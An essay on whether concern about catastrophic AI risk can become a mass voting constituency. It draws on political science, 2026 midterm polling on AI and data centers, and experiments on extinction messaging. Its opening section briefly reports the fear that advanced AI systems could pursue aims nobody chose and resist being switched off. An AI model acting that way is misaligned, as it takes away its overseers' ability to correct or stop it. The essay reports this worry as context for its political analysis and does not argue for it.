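# Whether AI risk can sustain a mass political constituency

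## What a mass political constituency is, and why AI safety advocates want one

Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Developers train AI systems on data instead of programming their behavior line by line, and they cannot reliably check what aims a system has picked up in training. People who worry about catastrophe expect companies to build systems that surpass humans at most tasks. They fear that such systems could pursue aims nobody chose and resist being switched off, or that a small group could use them to make weapons. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes an extreme version of this fear from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. He wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that if somebody builds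 a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards.

Present harms are those people already see or expect soon from AI, such as lost jobs, harm to children, higher power bills and surveillance. They often come from the same companies as the catastrophic risk, but a remedy for one can fail to reduce the other. A town that blocks a data center protects its own power supply, but the developer can train the same system somewhere else.

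Some people who fear an AI catastrophe now want large numbers of voters, members and donors to support them. This ambition is recent, and much of the AI safety field still doubts it.

### From insider strategy to public campaigning

AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, developed among researchers, technology executives and the officials they could reach. Its advocates followed an insider strategy, seeking change through experts, officials and company staff rather than public pressure. Many also thought publicity was dangerous, because talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might tempt somebody to race to build it. According to Transformer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller warning about superintelligence did help motivate the founding of OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies.

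Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's 2024 AI Act as results of the strategy. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the EU Act's duties for high-risk systems.

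From 2023 on, part of the field appealed to the public. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of advanced general-purpose AI, started that year. Activists protested outside company offices, and in 2025 a handful in the San Francisco Bay Area, the UK and India went on hunger strike. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published a book for general readers and in February 2026 met with Senator Bernie Sanders.

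The campaigners' case is mostly about politicians' incentives. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of PauseAI's organizers, da Rui and Fournes, imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing because her constituents write to her about other issues and her government is courting the industry she would have to fight. They also cite a real MEP, Saskia Bricmont, from a conference they held in Brussels in February 2026. In their summary, they write that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Later they report only that she agreed and asked for more public support, which is a weaker claim. One politician's polite reply to a group that was raising money is weak evidence. But the mechanism they describe is familiar in political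 science, and that literature helps define what the campaigners are trying to build.

### Five tests

A mass political constituency is a body of people large, committed and visible enough that politicians expect to gain or lose office by how they treat its issue. Five tests follow from that:

1. Many people agree with the demand, at least when a pollster asks.
2. The issue has salience for a good share of them. Salience is how much weight an issue has in people's minds or votes, as distinct from what they think about it.
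3. Some of them change their votes because of it.
4. They have organizations, with members and money, that outlast a single election or news story.
5. Politicians act partly because they expect these people to reward or punish them.

A mass movement is an organized effort to bring large numbers of ordinary people into sustained public action. It is one way to build a constituency, but a constituency can exist without much of a movement, as with pensioners who vote on pensions and never march. A movement can also march for years without making any politician fear losing a seat.

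### Agreement, salience and issue publics

People can support a policy without giving it much weight when they vote. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, the political scientist John Zaller (2012) concedes a large gap in the theory he is known for, which explains how party leaders shape public opinion. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their own partisans to adopt a new position on a major issue, but that those partisans then give the position little weight when choosing whom to vote for. If a majority supports regulating AI, most of that support could likewise have little effect on how people vote.

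People are more likely to vote on opinions they hold strongly. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse argued that many Americans have no meaningful attitudes even on major issues, but he also described the issue public, the minority of citizens who care about one issue enough to follow it and act on it. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that such people think about their issue often, see the candidates as further apart on it, and choose a presidential candidate partly on that basis. Their views also stay stable over long periods. People's material interests, social identities and values determine which issue they take up.

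Anand and Krosnick (2003), in *The Impact of Attitudes toward Foreign Policy Goals on Public Preferences*, compare engagement with an issue to a marriage and reckon that one person can manage a handful at most. Their subject was foreign policy, which, like catastrophic AI risk, plays out far from most people's daily lives. Their results for the 2000 US presidential election are somewhat encouraging for advocates of a remote cause, because opinions about foreign policy goals had a considerable effect on which candidate people preferred. The effect was largest among a goal's issue public and among people who follow public affairs in general, and it depended on the candidates taking clear and distinct stands. If both candidates hold the same position on AI risk, or none, even a voter who cares about nothing else has no way to vote on it.

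Issue publics are also small. *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger, 2023) concludes that they exist but are smaller and more particular than earlier scholars presumed. *Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, gives a rough idea of their size in Canadian local politics. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians, 45% named a municipal issue they cared about deeply, and the paper sorts their answers into 32 issue publics, from housing to snow removal. If these were equal in size, each would include about 1.4% of the population. Some are no doubt much bigger, but a cause backed by 1% of an electorate would not be unusual among them.

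The kind of salience a survey measures also matters. The usual measure, the most-important-problem question, asks people to name the country's main problem in their own words. Wikisum's *The origins of policy issue salience*, a graduate student's summary of a 2005 study by Miller, Krosnick and Fabrigar, distinguishes this national salience from personal salience, meaning the issue that matters most to the respondent. Personal salience predicts behavior much better, although politicians appear to respond to national salience. So an issue could rank near the bottom of the national list and still decide a few people's votes.

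*The Development of an Issue Public*, a study of Taylor Swift's fans, proposes that an issue public forms in two stages. First, a group shares a strongly felt interest or identity that has nothing to do with politics. Then its members learn from some event that a political issue affects the thing they care about. If AI threatens jobs or harms children, the obvious existing groups are workers in a trade and parents. The risk of human extinction from AI concerns everyone, which in practice may mean that no existing group treats it as its own issue.

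### Members, money and the free-rider problem

People can care about an issue without organizing around it. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy benefits everyone, each person enjoys it whether or not they helped win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which is known as the free-rider problem.

Suppose a person values the policy at *B*, joining costs *c*, and one more member raises the chance of success by *q*. Someone who considers only their own benefit will join if *qB* is greater than *c*. If *B* is $1 million and *q* is one in ten million (both invented figures), *qB* is ten cents, so that person will join only if joining costs less than ten cents.

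Safety from an AI catastrophe is about as pure a public good as possible, because an advocacy group cannot limit it to its members. AI companies, by contrast, are few, and each has billions of dollars at stake and keeps a good part of whatever it wins from government. Da Rui and Fournes are referring to this asymmetry when they write that widespread private concern amounts to almost no pressure if it is unorganized.

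Olson's remedy was to give members something that outsiders do not get, as unions and professional bodies do. Friendship and a sense of purpose can partly serve the same function. Altruism is another solution, because *B* is enormous for a person who counts everyone's survival as a benefit, so even a tiny *q* justifies the effort. This may be one reason why the field drew so much of its early talent and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. That early support is a poor guide to whether people with ordinary motives would join in large numbers.

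### What politicians can see

Politicians cannot observe salience directly, so they guess at it, even for people who have not yet formed an opinion. The political scientist V. O. Key called an opinion latent if it may not show up in polls but is likely to emerge and matter later. Zaller gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to preventing that, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

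Arnold, in *The Logic of Congressional Action*, built a theory of the US Congress on similar ground. Legislators weigh the preferences of attentive citizens, and also the preferences that inattentive citizens might acquire, in order to avoid trouble at a later election. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the 1990 book, lists four things that make such potential preferences count:

- magnitude, or how large the effect seems to the people who feel it;
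- timing, since citizens notice early effects and lose track of later ones;
- proximity, as when a neighbor loses a job;
- an instigator, meaning an articulate person who complains in public.

Catastrophic AI risk has magnitude, at least in theory, and many instigators, but it is weak on timing and proximity. A data center being built beside a school is strong on all four, which suggests that a legislator who fears that AI could rouse an inattentive public has more reason to fear this over present harms than over catastrophic risk.

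Movements try to spare politicians from guessing whether a bloc of voters supports a cause. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly held that they do this through public displays of four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In the examples Tilly (2004) gives in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, clergy and mothers with children show worthiness, matching badges and marching in ranks show unity, full streets and long petitions show numbers, and people who turn out in bad weather show commitment. Together, these displays suggest to politicians that such a bloc may exist.

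Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested this by showing Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure. The items varied in how worthy, united, numerous and committed the demonstrators appeared. Numbers and unity had the largest effects on how important the politicians found the issue, their position on it and what they intended to do about it. Worthiness also affected their position, and commitment affected how important they found the issue. These effects were in addition to those of the politicians' strong existing views. The study measured intentions, not votes in parliament.

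*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, which reports an experiment with 1,003 local politicians, attributes less influence to a protest's size. Peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions, while large ones mainly influenced what a party put on its agenda. The paper's explanation is that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support. If that is right, a large crowd from outside a politician's district has little influence, and AI campaigners would do better with modest turnouts in many places than with one large march in San Francisco or London.

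### Four things that resemble a constituency

A majority in a poll meets the test of agreement but may not meet any other. It has no formal members, and its views may never affect how people vote.

An interest group has an office, staff and money, but not necessarily any voters. Tilly points out that groups that already had resources and connections, such as manufacturers and doctors, mostly won their political rights by dealing directly with governments. Interest groups and constituencies can overlap. Enns and Wlezien, in *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, note that interest groups can mobilize issue publics as well as inform policymakers and fund campaigns. An AI safety think tank that briefs legislators is an interest group, and it becomes part of a constituency only when legislators see that voters support it.

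A protest wave draws large numbers of people only temporarily. Tilly and Sidney Tarrow's definition of a social movement, reproduced by the activist resource collection Commons Library, requires a sustained campaign that rests on organizations, networks, traditions and solidarities. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the term "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's regular supporters. They argue that only a movement built beforehand can use such a surge, which implies that the surge is not itself a constituency.

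A donor network can use its money to frighten politicians. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Such a network can pass the fifth test without any members. But its power lasts only as long as a few people keep donating, and it must spend money on advertising to win the votes that a constituency already has.

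### The vote arithmetic

Whether a constituency is large enough to worry a politician depends partly on how many votes it can move. If a share *s* of voters base their vote on the issue, and a fraction *p* of those switch from one candidate to the other because of it, the margin between the two candidates moves by 2*sp*, because each switcher takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

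All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, not estimates. If *s* = 1% and *p* = 40%, the margin moves by 2 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. In a race with 300,000 voters, 3,000 people base their vote on the issue, 1,200 of them switch, and the margin changes by 2,400 votes.

The 40% is a generous assumption, because some of those 3,000 people would have voted for the favored candidate anyway. If the group starts out evenly divided between the candidates, *p* cannot exceed 50%, and a value of 40% means that four out of five of the other candidate's supporters abandon that candidate, and usually their party, over AI. With *p* = 10%, the effect falls to 0.2 points.

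Opponents reduce this effect. If a share *s′* of voters decide on the issue in the other direction, and a fraction *p′* of them switch, the net effect is 2(*sp* − *s′p′*). A countermovement half as large and just as willing to switch cuts the 0.8 points to 0.4. One of equal size cuts it to zero, so the politician can ignore both groups.

People who would otherwise have stayed home count half as much as switchers, because they add a vote to one side without removing one from the other. To gain 0.8 points, a campaign needs switchers equal to 0.4% of voters or new voters equal to about 0.8%. Likewise, supporters who stay home in disgust reduce the margin half as much as those who switch to the opponent.

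A committed group has more influence when turnout is low. If 1,500 of the 3,000 also vote in a party primary with 60,000 voters, *s* is 2.5%, and at *p* = 40% the margin moves by 2 points. Primary voters also do not have to choose between their issue and their party, so *p* might be higher there. But in any election, the group changes the winner only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than this shift, and most races are not that close.

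### Two hard cases

A small group might be able to shift the margin by 0.8 points in every US House district. If 20 of the 435 seats are that close, the group passes the tests of salience and changed votes in those 20 districts, and the test of political response if the candidates notice. The other 415 members have no electoral reason to accommodate it. Whether the group is a *mass* constituency then depends on party leaders. If those 20 seats decide control of the House, leaders may press the whole party to accommodate the group, giving it national influence despite its small numbers. Otherwise, its influence remains local.

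Such a group's influence also depends on what other voters think. When most of them mildly agree with it, a politician can side with it without losing votes. When many disagree and care about the issue, *s′p′* grows and the group loses its advantage. Passive agreement therefore helps a committed minority, even though it wins no elections on its own.

The opposite case is a large majority that never votes on the issue. Its *s* is close to zero, so 2*sp* is too, whether the majority is 55% or 85%. By the third test it is not a constituency. Key and Arnold give a reason to doubt this, because politicians may act on what a silent majority might one day do. Wouters and Walgrave add that politicians need only believe that the public is watching and will react, and that it hardly matters whether they are right.

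The evidence that legislators do believe it is weaker than the theory. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in ten US states with majority opinion in the legislators' own districts. The votes matched that opinion 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Legislators' own ideology was the main explanation for their votes. Matsusaka found no reliable sign that competitive elections, term limits or media attention brought votes closer to opinion, and little support for theories in which legislators follow the public in order to be re-elected. These results are averages over many laws and do not isolate issues with an organized issue public. But they are a reason not to assume that a quiet majority in favor of AI regulation will pressure legislators into voting for it. They also suggest that a constituency may achieve more by helping to choose who holds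 office than by pressing incumbents. To influence that choice, it needs people who will vote on the issue when the candidates differ on it.

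## How much AI weighs in voters' choices

Pollsters got very different answers when they asked Americans how much AI mattered in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In CBS News' exit poll, over half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, CBS News, 2026). A few days later, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a Newsweek webinar that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills, 2026).

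Both figures can be right, because the pollsters asked different kinds of question. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked half of a Pew Research Center sample to name an issue in their own words. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) had people choose from a list. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) compares the exit polls with a survey by the firm TrueDot, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October. The results fall into two groups, depending on whether people had to choose one issue.

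| What people had to do | Poll (2026) | Who answered | Result for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue candidates should talk about | Pew, July 6–12 | 1,793 adults | 2% (technology or AI) | Daniller and colleagues |
| Pick the top priority for Congress | Navigator, May 5–14 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | 1% (AI) | Navigator Research |
| Give the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | Voters | 3% (AI data centers) | Reason |
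| Pick the most important of 15 issues in their vote | TrueDot, October 29 | 1,952 registered voters | 3% (data centers) | Lundry |
| Pick what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | Voters | 1% (AI) | Mills |
| Say how big a factor the issue was | NBC News exit poll, November | Midterm voters | 56% crucial or major (AI and data centers) | Lundry |
| Say how big a factor the issue was | AP Voter Poll, November | Midterm voters | About 25% crucial (AI data centers) | Lundry |
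| Say how much candidates' positions influenced them | TrueDot, October 29 | Half of its sample | 57% a lot or some (data centers) | Lundry |
| Say first whether those positions influenced them at all | TrueDot, October 29 | The other half | 33% influenced (data centers) | Lundry |

### When people can name only one issue

AI is less likely to come up in Pew's open question than in the others, because people have to think of the issue themselves. Economic answers made up 27% of the total, and another 27% of people had no answer. Pew counted technology and AI as one category, which made up 2%, or about 36 people.

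People answer very differently when they are given a list of topics. Pew asked the other half of its sample the same question with five topics to choose from. With the list, 47% chose the economy, compared with 27% without it, and 19% chose healthcare, compared with 4%. AI was not among the five topics, so people could only write it in. Listing it would probably have made little difference, since only 1% picked AI in Navigator's poll, where it was an option.

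Figures this low do not rule out a constituency. Only 1% of people answered Pew's open question with education, and another 1% with the environment, yet teachers' unions and environmental groups have members and money that politicians take seriously. In Navigator's May poll, housing also got 1% and the conflict with Iran 2%. Six months later, 74% of voters in the NBC exit poll called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor. Events in between may explain some of that difference, but much of it is probably because Navigator made people choose between issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 30% for all other issues.

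Reason argues that single-choice questions hide some of the anger about AI. Voters' main complaint about data centers is higher electricity prices, so a person with that complaint may well answer "cost of living." This is plausible, but it should give little encouragement to people who campaign on catastrophic risk, because "cost of living" accurately describes that voter's priority.

Rankings have a similar weakness, because an issue's rank depends on how finely the pollster divides the list. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* placed AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that it had gained the most importance over the past year. Listing groceries, rent and power bills separately instead of as one item can lower AI's rank without anybody caring about it less. An issue that starts near the bottom also has more room to gain importance. The firm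 tests which messages raise support for Democrats, and its slides omit the wording behind the ranking and the size of the gain.

### When people can say yes to everything

NBC's exit poll let voters call any number of issues important. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. Voters called an average of 3.8 of these five issues crucial or major, so 56% is low by comparison.

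NBC and the AP Voter Poll found similar shares of voters who called AI data centers "crucial," at 23% and one in four. Lundry contrasts the AP figure with NBC's 56% to show how much the answer depends on the question, but the 56% also includes voters who gave other answers. The two polls may not be independent, because American news organizations often share the cost of election surveys, and NBC, CBS and the AP also found almost the same opposition to a data center in the voter's own community (76%, 76% and about three-quarters). It is safer to treat all three polls as one piece of evidence, though probably a solid one, since the AP poll alone covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, as PBS News reports.

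An experiment in TrueDot's survey shows how much the wording matters. The firm split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% of all respondents said that data centers had influenced them. With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points, and this one was 24. Lundry's explanation is that many people will say anything a pollster asks about had some influence, unless they first get the chance to say that it had none.

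OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey. The company depends on data centers and gains if politicians conclude that voters do not care about data centers, which is a reason to be suspicious of the results. But OpenAI's funding probably does not explain the low single-choice figure, because NBC News also found 3% that month.

### How 1% and more than half can both be true

Among 100 voters who answer as NBC's respondents did, 56 would call AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but nearly all of those 56 would also cite corruption and the cost of living. If they could name only one issue, 55 of the 56 would have to choose something else to match Cygnal's 1%, and 53 would have to do so to match the 3% that TrueDot and NBC found in October. Even among the 23 who called AI crucial, at least 20 would have to rank another issue above it. The results can differ this much without anyone changing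 their mind or lying to a pollster. Cygnal's option was also "AI", while CBS reported on AI data centers, which are easier to picture.

The share of voters who base their vote on AI is probably closer to 1–3% than to 56%. A voter who is angry about corruption, prices and data centers, and who prefers the same candidate on all three, would have chosen that candidate even if data centers had not been an issue. The single-choice figure could still be too low, because someone who ranks AI third may switch candidates over it if the candidates look alike on the first two issues. To settle this, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, and none of the questions in the table does that.

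People can also want the government to act on an issue that did not decide their vote. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10% picked data centers, more than three times the share who called them the most important issue in their vote. Buchanan described a similar result from Cygnal, whose respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election.

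### Agreement is much wider than salience

Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 68% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. After the election, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that 3,000 midterm voters favored more regulation against AI's risks and threats by a 48-point margin, and favored by a 50-point margin guardrails to stop data centers from raising energy costs. Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026) found 86% support for making AI data centers pay for their own grid expansion.

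The last two polls probably overstate the support. Navigator, a progressive polling project, set a "progressive" position against a "conservative" one, and in the results it reports in full, the two sides add up to 100%. If the AI question had the same format, voters without an opinion had to choose one of the two positions, and one offered protection from threats. In its summary, Navigator also calls a 36-point lead on healthcare the strongest on any issue but gives bigger leads for AI, so the exact margins may be unreliable. Cygnal's question puts the cost on somebody else, which gives respondents little reason to refuse. Cygnal also sells its analysis of voters' views on energy and data centers.

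The majorities shrink when people have a neutral option. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters on October 27–30, 52% said new data centers are bad for the country and 26% said they are good, while 14% chose neither and 9% were unsure.

Questions about worry can also inflate the numbers. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people how concerned they were that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 52% were concerned. When the question specified a job loss because of AI, 56% were. Anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The gap is small, but it suggests that mentioning AI made some people more worried.

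The Annenberg result is harder to dismiss, and even if it considerably overstates support, a majority would still favor more regulation. Most people therefore agree about regulating AI, but the issue is much less salient, even among the same respondents. In Pew's July survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while 2% of those who got the open question named technology or AI. In Navigator's post-election poll, the lead for AI regulation was three times as large as the 16-point lead for the progressive position on lowering costs. If voters chose candidates by their most lopsided opinions, AI would have counted for more than prices in 2026, but prices are far ahead in every poll that compares the two.

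AI has weighed little in voters' choices partly because other issues compete with it, and partly because many voters saw no difference between the parties on it. In July 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Reason suggests that candidates were also hard to tell apart on data centers, because candidates from both parties had turned against the centers by the fall. If so, AI could decide more votes in an election where the candidates disagree about it. But voters who have never had to choose on AI haven't shown that they would put it above their party.

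### What the polls miss about catastrophic risk

None of these polls let people name human extinction or loss of control over AI as their main issue. The NBC, CBS, AP and TrueDot figures are about data centers, alone or together with AI. Pew's category covers all technology, so it could include a parent who wants limits on social media. Navigator's "risks and threats" could mean anything from fraud to human extinction.

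The closest question is from Blue Rose Research, which asked in January 2026 whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people. In that poll, 69% said mostly harmful and 17% said mostly beneficial. The question measures a belief about a hypothetical future, and respondents may have been thinking of unemployment. It also does not measure how much weight they give the belief. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 15% chose AI harms and 23% chose higher electricity bills.

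The single-choice polls set a rough ceiling on the share of people who put catastrophic AI risk first. If only 1% or 2% choose AI or technology as their top issue, probably only a small part of that group has catastrophic risk in mind, because the category also covers jobs, children and power bills. Many voters might not separate these concerns even if a pollster did. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the Newsweek webinar that the voters he heard from were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. Mills quotes him as saying they felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control.

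Ordinary polls survey too few people to detect a small group of voters who care most about AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of voters would put catastrophic AI risk first. In an electorate of 100 million, that is 500,000 people, but a poll of 2,000 would reach about ten of them, too few to distinguish from noise or to show who they are. The AP Voter Poll, with 80,000 respondents, would have reached about 400. Adding AI risk as an answer option in a survey that large would help more in determining whether a constituency exists than another small poll on whether people favor regulation.

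### Whether attention has grown

AI has become more salient since the last national election, though from almost nothing. Reason points out that in 2024 nobody would have named data centers as their top issue, so even 3% is a real increase. But much of the recent change in opinion has been about data centers, which voters can oppose without having thought about extinction. Annenberg found that opposition to a data center near the respondent's home rose by 12 points, to 61%, between the spring and summer of 2026. The share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI did not change, nor did the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, which stayed at 39%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September poll by the AP and the research center NORC, in which Americans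 were more concerned about AI's effects on the environment than a year earlier.

Senior congressional staffers did not expect AI to matter much to voters in the midterms. Punchbowl News surveyed them in spring 2026 for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), asking which three issues would be most important to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

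In September 2026, after most of these surveys, safety researchers began to resign from leading AI companies with public warnings about where the technology was heading. If the warnings made AI a voting issue for many people, polls in October and November should show it. Pew's figure for technology and AI in July was 2%. In October NBC and TrueDot each found 3% for data centers, and after the election Cygnal found 1% for AI. Even if the questions had been identical, a rise from 2% to 3% between samples of about 2,000 would be close to what chance alone can produce. The broader rankings did not change much either. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported on October 8 that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Three weeks later, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a Gallup survey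 (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

So the resignations did not make AI a leading issue by election day. They may have had a smaller effect, which these polls would probably have missed. A person alarmed by a researcher's warning about extinction had no reason to pick "data centers" from NBC's or TrueDot's options, and might have named the economy as their top issue while following the story closely. We also can't tell whether any extra attention lasted, because none of these pollsters asked the same question about AI risk all three times, before September, just afterwards and after the election.

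## Whether the danger of extinction moves people to act

Many people who want stricter rules for AI think campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Polls find widespread worry about it, but these critics doubt that such an abstract danger will get anyone to attend a meeting. Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues make this case in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI. All four want a public movement but don't think talk of extinction can build one.

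The case rests on claims about psychology. People care less about future harms, and large numbers of deaths numb their feelings. They can worry about only so many things, and they act when they think they can succeed. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

### Why a distant danger might leave people cold

*The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022) found that people across 61 countries generally prefer rewards now to rewards later. But choices between sums of money are weak evidence about fear. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a review of the research, concluded that most people already see climate change as happening here and now, and that making it seem closer does not reliably get them to do more about it.

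Distance in time is also an odd objection to AI risk, because many of those who warn of extinction expect it within years or decades. The danger seems distant mainly to people who don't believe them. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute some of this disbelief to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. The danger may also be starting to feel closer. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans have become more worried since 2021 about AI harming themselves, other people in the US and future people, though this worry could be about any kind of harm, not just extinction.

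The evidence that large numbers of victims dull people's feelings is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one named girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the studies of this effect and found it very small on average. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

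Another problem, which campaigners can at least try to address, is that many people seem not to have considered the future that extinction would rule out. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Without a prompt, fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. About three quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future.

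The psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a finite pool of worry, so that a new fear displaces an old one. The pandemic was a good test of this, and Evensen and colleagues (2021) found that concern about climate change in the UK barely fell between 2019 and June 2020. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on AI in experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms. So people appear able to take on a new worry without giving up an old one. But their free time and votes are limited, which is why AI does so badly in polls that allow only one answer.

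The last claim, that people act where they expect to succeed, has the best support. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) pooled earlier studies of collective action and found that people were more willing to join in if they believed it could work, although a sense of injustice and identification with the group also mattered. Most of those studies were correlational, and people who have already joined a campaign have a motive to believe it can work. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment for Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, and reported it in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*. They randomly assigned 3,493 UK adults to read one of five kinds of message about protest rights, or an unrelated text. Only the message that gave examples of successful protests increased the share who clicked through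 to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament (MP), by 2 percentage points. Of the five, that message changed attitudes the least.

Extinction campaigners cannot point to an extinction that their petition prevented, whereas a town that blocks a data center can see that it has won. Campaigners can still point to smaller wins, such as a new law. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that many people fear an AI catastrophe but feel powerless, and offers them seven projects to help with. If powerlessness is the main obstacle, campaigns can address it while still talking about extinction.

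Trippenbach and colleagues add that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. This claim comes from terror management theory, whose replication record is poor. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment at 21 laboratories and found no sign of the effect, though defenders of the theory objected to which laboratories the analysis included. Research on frightening messages, mostly about health, suggests the opposite. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers and found that such messages generally work, work better when they tell people what to do, and do not backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the death-avoidance mechanism operates in the case of AI, but their message test does not depend on that mechanism.

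### What the message tests found

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial of messages about AI with 3,467 British adults, committing to its analysis in advance. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On this index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

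The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that it measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were ready to act. The gap between 14 and 100 could also reflect a fairly modest difference in people's answers, depending on where the index sets its zero.

News coverage also affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written responses during the week of heaviest coverage of a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. The researchers' public warnings of September 2026 came half a year after the trial, so extinction might score differently if the trial were repeated now.

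In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the US. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A theme ranked higher the more often people picked its messages as most compelling and the less often they picked them as least compelling. Jobs came first and children second, weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last in every demographic group, but its detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

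This method ranks messages without showing how strong any of them is. People had to pick a best and a worst message in every set, even if they found all 18 alarming or would never sign a petition. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. In their protest study, Ostarek and colleagues used more than 30 texts for each kind of message to avoid this problem.

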